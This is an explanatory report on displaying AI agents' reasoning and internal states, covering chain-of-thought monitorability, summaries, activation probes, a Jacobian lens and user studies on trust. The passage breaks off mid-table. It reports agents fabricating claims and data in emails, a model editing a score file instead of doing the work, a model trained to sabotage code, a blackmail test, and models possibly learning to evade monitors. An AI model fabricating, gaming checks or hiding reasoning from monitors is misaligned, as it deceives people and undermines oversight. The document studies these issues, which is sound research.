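Some tasks are too difficult for a model to do without writing out the steps. On these tasks, much of the relevant reasoning has to appear in the text. Emmons and colleagues made this argument and tested it on Google's Gemini models. Dhoot's *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* (2026) repeated the test on 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash.

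The simple hints gave the answer directly. The complex ones required a calculation, such as converting the letters X and D to numbers (counting from A as 0), adding them and taking the remainder after dividing by four. Here, 23 + 3 = 26, which leaves a remainder of 2, so the hinted answer is C.

All 11 models followed simple hints without saying so more often than they picked the same option by chance, by between 3 and 38 percentage points. GPT-5.5 had the largest excess. For complex hints, the largest excess was 5 points, and models that followed them generally wrote out the calculation. Dhoot acknowledges that part of the drop may be because some models could not decode the complex hints and so ignored them.

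Models also differ in how much they need to write down. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 could multiply large numbers without written steps, while most of the others could not. Even when models could work without written steps, they concealed their use of a hint in less than 30% of cases. But they didn't need to mention the hint, and Dhoot warns that they could stop doing so if developers trained models to evade monitoring.

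The argument therefore holds when the model needs written steps for the task, the steps stay readable, and the display shows them in full. It might apply to an agent tracking down an obscure software fault. It hardly applies to the garden's agent, because choosing Sunday over Saturday afternoon takes no long calculation, and a note can influence that choice without appearing in the trace. Many decisions that interest viewers, such as whom to email or how to describe a setback, are probably easy in the same way.

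The argument may also be weaker for newer models, and activation readings more attractive. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Summaries and status labels

A summary of a trace cannot restore an influence that the trace left out, and it can also drop influences that the trace included. Suppose the deciding factor appears in 70% of traces and summaries keep it in half of those. Viewers would then see it in 35% of cases.

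There is little direct evidence on how accurate these summaries are. According to *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026), the summaries displayed for Claude models are about a fifth as long as the reasoning behind them, and one summary of work on a mathematics problem covered only the formatting of the answer. A viewer would not have known from that summary that it left out the mathematics.

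A second model can also accept too many of the first model's claims. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a model check 99 claims from agents' reports against the logs, and checked the same claims by hand. The model accepted 67% of them and the human reader 36%. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* likewise found that models acting as judges gave more credit to confident wording, whether or not the agent had succeeded. Both studies tested judging, not summarising, but they suggest that a model writing a public summary could present an agent's false claim as a neutral observation.

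As summaries get shorter, they start to resemble status labels. Only 11.5% of the coding sessions contained any displayed thinking, and its median length was 40 characters, about enough for "Checking the weekend calendar for clashes". Whether a viewer can rely on such a label depends on what produced it. If the software displays "reading calendar" whenever it sends a calendar request, the label is a shortened log entry and a viewer can rely on it. If a model writes the label, it is a very short self-report. "Analysing" gives the viewer almost no information in either case, because the page would show the same word whether the agent was working carefully or had spent an hour repeating the same steps without progress.

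### False reports in AI Village

The AI Village team found public mismatches between its agents' records and their reports. In *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, the team's November 2025 blog post, Tekofsky examined about 300 emails that four Claude agents had tried to send to charities and games journalists over two weeks. Most contained false claims. The agents had also invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone.

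One false claim began when the agents were promoting their screening tool for poverty benefits and the charity Heifer International turned it down in separate replies to two of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that the polite refusal showed that Heifer had reviewed the tool, and told the other agents that this was "social proof". Claude Opus 4.1 understood its own rejection correctly at first, but its description changed over dozens of emails until it was claiming that Heifer had validated the tool and was deploying it around the world.

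Someone investigating what had happened would have learned something different from each part of the display. The received emails showed two rejections. Opus 4.1's memory contained both the rejection it had received and the claim of social proof, and the software included both in every prompt. The memory therefore shows that Opus had the correct information, but not why it wrote the opposite. Tekofsky found no stated intention to lie or exaggerate in the Claude agents' traces. The model-written timeline contained a different error, the statement that none of the charities had replied.

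The same thing happened when the agents promoted a daily puzzle game. Claude Sonnet 3.7 made up teacher testimonials and player numbers. Its visible reasoning mentioned only a plan to include growth figures "to demonstrate relevance". This would look like ordinary marketing to anyone who did not know the figures were invented. Gemini 2.5 Pro, by contrast, sent seven accurate emails.

False information could also get into memory. When OpenAI's o3 could not find the data it needed, it often made up a plausible placeholder and later treated it as real. Tekofsky suspects that the agent dropped the warning that the data was fake when it compressed its notes. A viewer reading the later memory would have seen the same notes the model was using, with the invented data presented as fact.

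The team then searched the agents' reasoning on a much larger scale. Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* reports that a review of 109,000 reasoning summaries found 64 cases, about one summary in 1,700, where an agent expressed an intention to fabricate something and then did so. In November, the team had not noticed any such cases, so the search found behaviour that months of watching had missed.

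The 64 cases don't show how often the agents misled people, because they exclude false claims with no stated intention behind them, such as the ones about Heifer, and the review missed any intentions that the summaries left out. Tekofsky also treats the Village only as proof that such behaviour can happen. Each model had a single running copy with its own accumulated memory, and the agents picked up one another's mistakes in the chat. For example, o3 imagined a contact list of 93 people, and the group lost more than eight hours to it before anyone established that it did not exist.

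## Can a display show the network's internal state and not only its words?

Unlike most of the text on a public display, a reading of the network's activations would not depend on the model's own account of itself. Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) argued in *The System Model and the User Model* that AI systems should have instrument panels built on such readings, as cars have fuel gauges and ovens have thermometers.

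### The case for an instrument panel

The proposal depends on two conjectures. One is that neural networks contain models of parts of the world that people can learn to read. The other is that simple data about those models would help users as a speedometer helps a driver. Viégas and Wattenberg expected two of these models, the User Model and the System Model, to matter in almost any system. The User Model is what the network has inferred about the person talking to it. The System Model covers features of the network's overall behaviour, such as whether it is writing fiction or fact.

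They wanted to show the User Model because a chatbot's advice can depend on assumptions that the user never sees. In Portuguese, which often marks the gender of the person addressed, ChatGPT used masculine forms for one user until she mentioned wearing a dress, then switched to feminine ones. An English speaker would not have noticed the change. They point out that a 53-year-old in London would want to know if the advice was meant for a teenager in Cleveland.

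The System Model matters more for safety. If researchers could find a feature related to deception, a warning light could come on before the user noticed anything odd in the text. Viégas and Wattenberg (*Dashboards for AI*, 2025) add that such a reading would give people information that the system might not be able to use, which would help if the system ever tried to harm them. They also hope that common gauges would lead to common standards, as speedometers make speed limits practical.

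The 2023 essay called itself "tentative and untested". Its authors acknowledged the opposing view that language models are haphazard collections of statistics, but replied that even a few readable features would be useful. They also accepted that a readout might help someone push a chatbot towards harmful output, but thought the benefits probably outweighed that risk.

Their defence of imperfect gauges is less convincing for a public display, because viewers have no direct way to check a gauge of an AI agent's internal state. On a Tesla's screen, the surrounding cars sometimes jump between lanes at a stop light, which reminds the driver that the system's picture of the road is fallible. The driver can also look through the windscreen to see where the cars are.

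### How a probe becomes a gauge

Suppose the community garden's operator wants a gauge that shows when the agent is writing something the network represents as false. The operator would build a probe in four steps:

1. **Collect activations.** Run the model on many sentences and save the numbers at one layer (one stage of the network's processing) at the end of each sentence.
2. **Label them.** Mark each saved set 1 if the sentence was false and 0 if it was true.
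3. **Fit a linear classifier.** A training program finds a weight for each number, so that the weighted sum is high for the examples marked 1 and low for the others. The operator tests the result on examples that the program has not seen.
4. **Turn the score into a gauge.** Convert the weighted sum to a value between 0 and 1 and show it as a percentage or a dial.

The formula for the last two steps is:

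**p = σ(w · a + b), where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ)**

Here **a** is the list of activations, **w** is the list of weights and *b* is a constant. The dot means that the software multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results.

A real network has thousands of activations per layer, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the activations are 2, −1 and 0.5, the weights are 0.8, −0.4 and 1.2, and the constant is −1.6. The weighted sum is 1.6 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 2.6, and adding the constant gives 1. Since σ(1) is about 0.73, the gauge shows 73%. That figure is the classifier's estimate of the probability that the sentence belongs with the examples marked 1, not a measure of the network's confidence in anything.

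The probe uses whatever separates the two groups. If the false sentences in the training set happened to be longer, the probe might partly measure length, and it would still pass a test on sentences from the same source.

Even a good probe misleads when the property it detects is rare. Suppose the gauge lights up for 90% of false sentences and stays dark for 90% of true ones. If the agent writes 1,000 sentences and ten are false, the gauge will light up for about nine false sentences and 99 true ones.

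| | Gauge lights up | Gauge stays dark | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False sentences | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Other sentences | 99 | 891 | 990 |
| Total | 108 | 892 | 1,000 |

Only nine of the 108 warnings are right, about one in twelve. With the same gauge, 90% of the warnings would have been right if half the sentences had been false. Builders often train and test probes on roughly balanced examples, so viewers can infer little about a warning on a live page from high accuracy in the laboratory.

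Serious misconduct by agents may be much rarer than one sentence in a hundred. If a gauge with these error rates checked 109,000 items containing 64 real cases, the figures from Tekofsky's review of AI Village, it would give about 58 correct warnings and almost 10,900 false ones.

The operator could require a higher score before the light comes on. If that cut false alarms to one in 1,000 but caught only half the false sentences, the garden's page would show five correct warnings and about one false alarm. Five false sentences would get no warning, and viewers might take the unlit gauge as a sign that those sentences were true.

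### A panel for the chatbot's view of its user

Chen, Wu and colleagues, including Viégas and Wattenberg, built TalkTuner, a working display of the User Model (*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, 2024). It estimates a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model from Meta.

The team could not find suitable conversations with labelled users, so it had language models write 13,900 conversations with imagined users. After each conversation, the software added an unfinished sentence such as "I think the age of this user is" and recorded the activations at that sentence's last word. The team trained a separate probe for each category, such as "adolescent" or "older adult". The best probes were right on 94–98% of the invented conversations held back for testing.

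A panel beside the chat shows the leading estimate for each attribute and updates during the conversation. Users can "pin" a value, such as by setting "male" to 100%, and see a new reply. Pinning adds a fixed pattern to the activations at several layers, so it changes the network's state without changing the user's words.

To test these controls, the researchers asked the chatbot 30 questions per attribute under opposite settings, such as high and low socioeconomic status. GPT-4 correctly matched the replies to their settings for 93–100% of the questions. In one case, the chatbot had offered both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but after socioeconomic status was set to low, it claimed there were no direct flights.

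The controls used a second set of probes, trained at a different point in the conversation. The original probes were slightly better at reading the attributes but worse at changing the replies, succeeding 80–93% of the time. A more accurate gauge can therefore be less closely tied to what the model does.

In a test of the system, nineteen people asked for advice on a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. They used a plain chatbot, then one with the panel and one with both the panel and its controls. After six turns, the panel's estimates of age, gender and education matched participants' own descriptions 78% of the time.

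That is well below the laboratory figure, and 78% does not establish that the panel could tell people apart. All 19 participants had degrees, at least 17 fell in the "adult" category, and 11 were women. A panel that always showed "adult, female, college-educated" would have been right at least 82% of the time for this group, though the actual panel did not know the group's makeup in advance.

Some of the panel's errors were still informative. It classified one man as female, and the chatbot kept suggesting dresses, so the panel had apparently revealed the assumption behind the advice. A written explanation can easily leave out this kind of influence.

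Nearly half of the participants identified biased behaviour, often by using the controls to change their apparent identity and comparing the replies. Three found that the chatbot gave more detailed answers when they set their gender to male. Another asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives and, after setting his status to low, received an eight-day one.

Ten participants connected their trust in the chatbot to how accurately the panel described them, and discovering stereotypes often reduced that trust. These are mostly comments from a small, highly educated group, so they cannot show that participants became better at judging when to trust the chatbot. A correct guess at someone's age is also poor evidence that the exercise plan is sound. Participants still wanted to see the User Model (6.11 out of 7), although five found the chatbot's inferences about them uncomfortable and seven raised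 privacy concerns.

### A forecast of a chatbot's personality

In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) built a display closer to the System Model. It is for people who design their own chatbots by writing a system prompt, the standing instructions that set a chatbot's personality. Before the designer starts a conversation, a circular chart shows the predicted strength of the chatbot's traits, such as empathy, formality and sycophancy (a tendency to flatter or agree).

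The method resembles a probe but does not train a classifier. For each of eight traits, a Claude model wrote 40 situations and five pairs of opposite instructions, such as to respond with compassion or with detachment. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, answered every combination, giving 400 replies per trait. GPT-4.1-mini rated the replies, and the researchers kept those that showed the intended behaviour. They then averaged the activations for each side of the trait and subtracted one average from the other. The result, **b**, is a direction in the network's activations that runs from one end of the trait to the other.

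When a designer submits a prompt, the software takes the activations at its last token, **a**, and calculates how far they lie along that direction:

**s = (a · b) ÷ ‖b‖**

The denominator is the length of **b**. If there were only two activations, **a** = (2, 1) and **b** = (3, 4) would give a score of (6 + 4) ÷ 5 = 2. The software then divides a positive score by the highest score the team obtained from prompts written to be as extreme as possible. If that highest score was 4, the chart shows the trait at 50%.

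To check the scores, the researchers had Claude write prompts that asked for each trait at levels from 1 to 5. The requested level explained 73–90% of the variation in scores for five traits, including empathy and toxicity, but only 56–57% for sycophancy and encouragement and 34% for hallucination (making things up). Shorter prompts tended to get stronger scores for the same content.

These checks compared the scores with the behavior requested in the prompts, not with how the resulting chatbots behaved. They therefore don't show whether a prompt that asks for honesty will produce a chatbot that flatters users, which a designer needs to know.

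In the experiment, 80 American adults designed a chatbot for emotional support and talked to it for up to ten minutes. Everyone first predicted how strongly their chatbot would show each trait. Then 42 participants saw the chart, and the other 38 saw only definitions of the traits. The predictions differed significantly from the scores on 11 of the 15 traits that the researchers could analyse. Participants expected more honesty and less sycophancy than the scores indicated.

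In *3 Questions* (2026), an MIT Media Lab interview about the work, Pataranutaporn describes this result as people incorrectly predicting their chatbot's personality. The result shows only that people's predictions differed from the gauge's scores. Karny and colleagues acknowledge that converting participants' ratings to the gauge's scale may have made their predictions look more extreme. The predictions also rose and fell with the scores on all 15 traits, so participants had a reasonable idea of which prompts would produce more of a trait.

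After the conversation, people who had seen the chart rated their trust in the chatbot at 5.60 out of 7, compared with 5.13 for those who had not. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.042), but it was the only significant result among ten questionnaire comparisons. The change in trust from before the chart to after the conversation did not differ significantly between the groups. Together, these results are weak evidence that the chart increased trust.

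There was no sign that the chart improved the designs. Both groups revised their prompts about equally often, produced chatbots with similar scores, and were similarly confident about predicting unintended behaviour. People who saw the chart still rated it 5.98 out of 7 for helpfulness. It may have given at least one of them a useful warning. This participant had asked for truth and honesty, saw that the chart did not show these as priorities, and then received false information from the chatbot.

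A single forecast would suit a long-running agent poorly because its context keeps changing. Pataranutaporn says in the interview that a follow-up study shows people how the readings drift during a conversation, and that seeing this makes them better at anticipating changes and less overconfident.

### Words that the network has not written

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) uses a Jacobian lens to list the words that a network's current state makes it more likely to produce, now or later, even if it never writes them. Unlike a probe, the lens does not require its builder to decide in advance what to look for.

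To build the lens, the Anthropic team calculated how a small change in the activations at each layer would affect the network's final state at that point and at later points in the text. They averaged these effects over 1,000 prompts, which gave one table of numbers, *J*, per layer. Reading the activations *h* then takes one calculation:

**word scores = softmax(W · norm(J · h))**

Multiplying by *J* estimates how *h* would usually affect the final state. "Norm" rescales the numbers, *W*, the network's own table for scoring words, converts them into word scores, and "softmax" turns the scores into probabilities. The most probable words are the readout. Because of the averaging, the lens picks out what the network could generally put into words, not just the next word it will produce.

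In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the readout although it was in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with a similar unspoken step, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time.

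The patterns behind these readouts accounted for at most 10% of the variation in the activations, but they accounted for most of the effect when the model reported a concept or used it in several steps of reasoning. The researchers compare these patterns to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists believe makes information available across the human brain.

The paper points out that a probe may recover information that a network encodes but does not use. The swaps test whether the network uses that information. But a public page would normally show only the readout, and a word can appear there without affecting the task. When Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared both when the model had to name the language and when it only had to continue the text. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the language the model named, but the model still continued the text in Spanish.

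The readout can also omit information the network is using. Sonnet 4.5 broke lines of text at about the right width, which requires keeping track of their length, but numbers appeared in the readout only when the task explicitly called for the count. A panel showing the readout could therefore be empty while the network was doing something relevant.

The readouts could still reveal things an agent's own account omits. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 was supposed to improve a system's performance but edited the score file instead. The word "manipulation" appeared in the readout as the model typed the false values. Researchers had also trained a model in a way that led it to sabotage code. Its readouts included "secretly" and "fraud" even on ordinary requests, while those of an unmodified model did not.

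Without that context, viewers could misread such words. In another test, Sonnet 4.5 read emails that gave it a chance to blackmail an executive, and the readout included "leverage" and "blackmail". The unmodified model never attempted blackmail in this scenario. Its readout also contained "fake" and "fictional", and when the researchers suppressed patterns of that kind, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. Viewers of a live panel showing only "blackmail" could not tell whether the model was recognising a possibility, considering it or rejecting it.

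A display built on the lens would need very restrained captions.

| What appears | What the caption could claim | What it could not claim |
|---|---|---|
| "Spider" before the answer "8" | This word ranked high in the readout | This concept produced the answer, unless a swap had confirmed it |
| "Blackmail" while the agent reads an email | The readout included this word at that point | The agent intends to blackmail someone |
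| No numbers while the agent wraps lines | No number ranked near the top | The network is not tracking length |
| "Damn" after an instruction not to think of a bridge | The readout included this word | The agent feels annoyed |

The last row comes from a real result. Gurnee and colleagues tentatively interpret "damn" as a trace of the model monitoring its own failure, but did not show that the failure caused the word to appear. Anthropic says the experiments do not show that Claude can have experiences. Viewers may still read such words as evidence that it does, and a caption alone may not prevent that.

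The list format also leaves out how the concepts relate to each other, and it splits an idea such as "prompt injection" (text planted to manipulate a model) into separate words. Some readouts make no sense even to the researchers. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, note that about 25 words may be active at once but that many are redundant, and later analyses suggested about six coherent ideas. A panel that presented each word as a separate thought would exaggerate the number of ideas active at once.

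The method has also been used on open models. In the commentary, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind independently replicates some findings on one, and Hugging Face's explainer *J-Space* reproduces a small example on another. Anthropic has also released code. An operator could therefore build a public version with an open model, but not with rented access to Claude.

### When viewers cannot test the gauge

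People in both user studies could check what the display showed. TalkTuner's users knew their own age and gender, and could change a setting to see what happened. The chatbot designers in the other study could talk to their chatbot and compare its behaviour with the chart. A person watching somebody else's agent usually has neither the relevant facts nor the controls, and neither study tested such viewers.

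Viewers of a public display would have to rely heavily on the labels, which the builder chooses. In the neural transparency chart, "honest" is the opposite end of the sycophancy scale, so a chatbot that bluntly contradicts everyone could score as honest while stating falsehoods. "Truthful" is the opposite end of the hallucination scale, which had the weakest results in the researchers' check. A designer may soon discover the problem by talking to the chatbot, but someone who sees "Honest: 80%" on a public page would probably take it as a finding about the agent's character.

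TalkTuner's User Model panel showed people what the chatbot guessed about them. On the garden's public page, the same panel would show strangers the agent's guesses about Dilys, including her age and social class, and she would have no way to correct them.

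## Do viewers understand an agent better when they can see inside it?

An accurate display is of little use if viewers misread it. The closest experiments come from robotics. In 2016 and 2017, three researchers at the University of Bath reported experiments in which untrained people watched a small robot, some with a live view of its control program and some without. Most research on robot transparency had looked at people working with a robot, but this team was interested in people who come across one unexpectedly. Its participants were in a position much like that of an AI agent's outside viewers.

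The team wanted to know how accurate people's mental models were, meaning their working ideas of what a system is doing and why.

### A robot with its program on display

The robot was a cheap tracked vehicle that searched an enclosed pen for humans. Its program had six "drives", each with a condition that triggered it and a priority that let it interrupt lower-priority drives. For example, one drive kept the robot roaming and another made it back away from obstacles. When the robot sensed heat near an obstacle, a drive called Detect Human could make it move about and flash coloured lights, to encourage any person there to move in front of its heat sensor.

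The display showed this program as a diagram and highlighted each part as it ran. The researchers hid most of the lower-level steps, so viewers mainly saw the names of the six drives light up. Nobody explained the diagram to them.

*What Does the Robot Think?* (Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson, 2016) reported the first experiment, in which 45 people watched a five-minute video of the robot online. The team split them into two groups with similar backgrounds. One group of 22 saw only the video, and the other 23 saw it with the display added. *Improving Robot Transparency* (Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson, 2017) added a second experiment with 55 adults at a science centre in Bristol, who sat beside the pen for at least three minutes. A large monitor showed the live display to 27 of them and was off for the other 28.

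Afterwards, participants wrote down what they thought the robot's task was, why it stopped every so often, why its lights flashed and what the researcher in the pen was doing. One researcher, who did not know which group each person belonged to, gave each answer 0 points if it was wrong or missing, 1 if it was partly right and 2 if it was right. In the video experiment, the team dropped the question about stopping because people had understood it in different ways. That left three questions and a maximum of 6 points:

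**Mental-model accuracy = points scored ÷ maximum points**

Someone who correctly described the task, partly explained the lights and misjudged what the researcher was doing would score 2 + 1 + 0 = 3 out of 6, or 50% accuracy.

| | Video only | Video with display | In person, no display | In person with display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 22 | 23 | 28 | 27 |
| Average accuracy score, 0 to 6 | 1.86 | 3.39 | 1.89 | 3.52 |
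| Said they understood what the robot was trying to do | 68% | 74% | 50% | 89% |
| Said the robot was thinking | 36% | 65% | 46% | 56% |
| Average rating of its intelligence, 1 to 5 | 2.64 | 2.74 | 2.96 | 3.15 |

The display raised accuracy from about 31% to between 56% and 59%, a statistically significant difference in both experiments (p = 0.0065 on video and p = 0.0013 in person). At the science centre, visitors who saw the display were eight years younger on average than those who did not, and more of them had technical degrees. These differences probably do not explain the gain, because it was almost the same in the video experiment, where the groups were more alike.

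Some of the gain may have come from participants reading the labels. A participant who saw "Detect Human" light up could write that the robot was looking for humans without understanding much else. That is a limited understanding, though still useful to a stranger.

The display also helped some people much more than others, since scores varied more widely among those who saw it. Several people with technical degrees watched the video with the display and still guessed wrong. One thought the robot was building a 3D map and might be about to throw something into a bucket. Only one person in that group realised that the robot was in sleep mode during its longer pauses, although the display highlighted the Sleep drive each time. To explain what they didn't understand, viewers seem to have relied on what they could see in the pen and what they already believed about robots.

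People's own sense of whether they understood the robot was a poor guide to their scores. Among those who saw only the video, 68% said they understood the robot's objective, but their average accuracy was 31%. Adding the display to the video improved accuracy but did not significantly change how many people said they understood. Among people who saw the robot in person, the display increased both.

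### Why did the robot seem to think more?

Among people who watched the robot on video, 15 of the 23 who also saw the display said that the robot was thinking, compared with 8 of the 22 who saw the robot alone. The team had expected the opposite, that seeing the robot's program would make people less inclined to describe it in human terms. Yet the two groups rated the robot's intelligence almost equally.

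Wortham and colleagues suggest that people underestimate how hard it is to move around a room. The display showed a surprising amount of planning behind this seemingly simple task, and people may have called that planning "thinking". They may have reserved the word "intelligent" for conscious decisions, or been unsure what it meant, since the ratings were middling and varied widely.

Other explanations are possible. A robot that sits still looks idle, whereas a diagram with a highlighted box suggests that something is going on inside. People also say that a computer is "thinking" while it works something out, so a viewer could describe the robot accurately and answer yes without believing that it had a mind. Viewers could answer only yes or no, so their answers don't show which meaning of "thinking" they meant, and they were not asked whether the robot had feelings or experiences.

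The results also don't show that understanding the robot better made people think of it as a thinker. The team compared the two groups' averages but did not report whether the people with the most accurate answers were also the ones who said yes. The display could have improved people's understanding and, separately, led them to see the robot as a thinker.

The finding is also fragile. Its p-value was 0.050, at the usual threshold for significance. If one person in the display group had answered no instead of yes, the p-value would have been about 0.10. The difference was smaller in the in-person experiment and not statistically significant (p = 0.50). Across both experiments, 30 of the 50 people who saw the display said the robot was thinking, compared with 21 of the 50 who did not see it. A simple test on the combined figures gives a p-value of about 0.07.

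A follow-up with the same robot did not reproduce the effect. In *Improving Robot Transparency*, Rotsidis, Theodorou and colleagues (2019) gave some of their 45 participants a phone app that showed the robot's program beside it in the camera view. The app made no difference to whether people said the robot was thinking (p = 0.88). But people who used it rated the robot as more alive (3.27 out of 5, compared with 2.39) and were more willing to trust a robot like it in their homes. These secondary results need particular caution because the paper is inconsistent about which group is which and misprints some of its statistics.

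The researchers have also drawn different conclusions from this work. Theodorou writes in his 2019 doctoral thesis, *AI Governance Through a Transparency Lens*, that people who saw the displays in three robot studies had a "reduced perception of the robots as anthropomorphic". The published answers about thinking and being alive do not support that claim, though the displays may have discouraged some of the more fanciful guesses about the robot's purpose. In a 2016 article for the World Economic Forum, Wortham welcomed the video result as a sign that robots could be "transparently machines" yet "still engaging".

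At most, these experiments suggest that operators of public displays should not assume that showing viewers an agent's inner workings will make it seem less like a thinking being.

### Speech, appearance and the 59% ceiling

The team also tried a version of the robot that announced its decisions aloud. Hearing the decisions improved people's understanding about as much as the visual display had, but did not significantly affect their emotional response (Wortham and Rogers, 2017, *The Muttering Robot*).

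Theodorou, Wortham and Bryson (2017), in *Designing and implementing transparency for real time inspection of autonomous robots*, point out that a robot of this kind may call on parts of its plan thousands of times a minute. A screen can show many of these calls by making parts of a diagram blink, but a spoken account has to leave most of them out.

Speech may also raise viewers' confidence more than it should. *Using Other Minds*, Wortham's 2018 doctoral thesis, reports that people who watched a video of a talking robot became much more confident that they understood it. Wortham suggests that talking robots might deceive people more easily than silent ones. The speech did make people more accurate, so some of the extra confidence may have been justified. But language-model agents constantly produce fluent sentences, and a viewer could easily mistake understanding the sentences for understanding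 the agent.

The thesis also tested a simple bee-like cover for the robot. People found the covered robot more intelligent and likeable than the plain one, although the two behaved almost identically. The cover seems to have improved people's accuracy by making them watch the robot more closely, but it also drew their attention away from the display, making the display less helpful. A friendly animated character next to an agent's activity log might have a similar effect.

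Average mental-model accuracy did not exceed 59% in any of the thesis's experiments, which included online studies with larger and more international samples. This must be a ceiling on group averages, because scores within the groups varied too much for nobody to have done better. It matches the 3.52 out of 6 scored by science centre visitors who had the display, although the maximum score in that experiment is unclear. The team reworded the question about stopping and counted it again, and four questions would give a maximum of 8, but the paper still describes the scale as 0 to 6.

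The ceiling also depends on these particular questions and one way of scoring them, so it is not a general limit on how well people can understand machines. But after a few minutes of watching, people misunderstood much of the robot's behaviour, even though it had only six drives and the display named all of them.

### Making a reasoning trace easier to read

The robot's display was a compact diagram, but a reasoning trace can run to thousands of words, and a viewer may give up before finding anything useful. *ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a different layout would help.

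They took three traces from the language model DeepSeek-R1, one each for a reading question, a logic puzzle and a simple arithmetic problem. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, sorted each trace into phases: defining the problem, finding a first solution, checking it and giving the final answer. It also summarized each phase. The software showed the phases either as expandable blocks or as a timeline from left to right. In both, readers saw the summaries first and could click to see the original text.

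Eighteen participants, mostly from technical fields, each saw all three traces, one as raw text, one as blocks and one as a timeline. The researchers varied the order and which trace appeared in which layout. After each trace, participants answered questions about what the model had done and whether its answer was right, then rated how hard the task had been.

| | Raw text | Blocks | Timeline |
|---|---|---|---|
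| Median score for summarising the model's strategy, 0 to 2 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Median error in estimating how much of the trace was checking | 14.6 points | 0.3 points | 0.3 points |
| Found the step where the model became confident | 11 of 18 | 13 of 18 | 8 of 18 |
| Median rating for ease, 1 to 7 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Median workload, 0 to 100 | 20.5 | 12.5 | 15 |
| Judged the model's answer correctly | 17 of 18 | 17 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
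| Median rating for logical soundness, 1 to 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

The evidence that the new layouts reduce effort is fairly good. Participants found the timeline significantly easier than the raw text, and the blocks significantly less demanding. One participant compared the raw text to "a book without chapters", and all but one preferred one of the new layouts. Participants did not finish significantly faster with the new layouts, though, perhaps because they spent time exploring or clicking.

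The evidence for better comprehension is more mixed. The largest improvement was in estimating how much of the trace the model spent checking its work, but both new layouts displayed that share, so participants only had to read it off. Their summaries also scored higher, but Felder and colleagues do not report that this difference was statistically significant. The timeline was worse than raw text at helping people find the point where the model became confident. Answers to that question were also harder to score than it might seem, since four participants chose an earlier step, in the phase where the model first solved the problem.

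The layouts did show people how much of the model's trace consisted of checking and refining its answer, which they might otherwise have missed. These steps made up about 65% of the trace for an arithmetic problem that required adding 48 and half of 48, and 88% for the reading question. Several participants were surprised by how often the model repeated itself.

The effect of these discoveries on trust is less clear. Some participants had more doubts after seeing the repeated checks, while most of the others associated trust with understanding the process better. Felder and colleagues argue that seeing a model's flaws helps people calibrate their trust, but their experiment could not test this properly because the problems were so easy to check that nearly everyone judged the answers correctly with any layout. A proper test would need a mix of right and wrong answers that participants could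 not easily verify.

### From a control program to written reasoning

The robot's display and ReTrace helped people understand different things. The software that chose the robot's actions also reported each part of the program as it ran, so when Detect Human lit up, that drive was directing the robot. Wortham wanted future robots to have this reporting built into their low-level code, "so it has to tell it like it is".

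Operators of language-model agents cannot do the same, because the network has no short list of named drives to display. The trace is text that the model produced, and it can leave out whatever determined the decision. Felder and colleagues note that ReTrace does not assess whether a trace matches the model's underlying processing. Their participants were learning what the trace contained, partly from another model's summary of it.

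An agent's activity log is more like the robot's display, because the surrounding software writes it while carrying out the agent's requests. The robot experiments are therefore some evidence that a live log with plain labels would help strangers follow what an agent is doing, but much weaker evidence that a reasoning trace would help them understand its reasons. An agent that works for hours on an open-ended goal is also much harder to follow than a robot in a pen, and viewers may well do worse than 59%.

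The difference affects how researchers could mark viewers' answers. The Bath team could check each answer against a program it had written. Researchers might instead ask people watching the community garden's agent why it offered Dilys Sunday. A viewer who cited the school's booking, the only reason in the agent's trace, would do well in a test like ReTrace's. But the note about Dilys's operation may also have affected the offer, so the researchers would have to rerun the request without the note before marking the answer.

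Asking viewers to predict behaviour would avoid some of this difficulty. Researchers could show them a new booking request, ask what the agent will offer, and then run the agent several times to find out. NYU Tandon's *Seeing Through a Robot's Eyes* describes a newer study in which people anticipated a robot's behaviour significantly better when a phone showed them its goals, planned routes and safety zones. However, showing people a planned route comes close to giving them the answer, so a fair test for an agent would use requests whose outcome did not already appear on the page.

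## Does visible reasoning make people trust the system too much?

A viewer can follow an agent's reasoning and still misjudge whether to believe its conclusion. In experiments, people generally accept more of an AI system's answers when the answers come with some explanation of its reasoning. This is harmful only if the extra answers they accept are wrong. Most participants were using a chatbot or a decision aid themselves, so the results apply only indirectly to people who just watch an agent.

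### When people know something the AI does not

In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) had 752 people act as hiring managers. Each participant judged 40 invented candidates, with ten past hiring decisions as a guide. Participants saw every candidate's scores for education and experience. For the last 20 candidates, they also saw a score for personality fit, which mattered more than either of the others. The AI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, never had the personality score, and the researchers told participants so. The researchers designed the task so that the AI would be more accurate than people without the personality score but less accurate than people with it.

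Participants made an initial decision on each candidate, then saw the AI's recommendation and made a final decision. They earned 7.5 cents for each correct decision. One group saw only a message that the AI was thinking, the second read one line of reasoning, and the third read three lines.

| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
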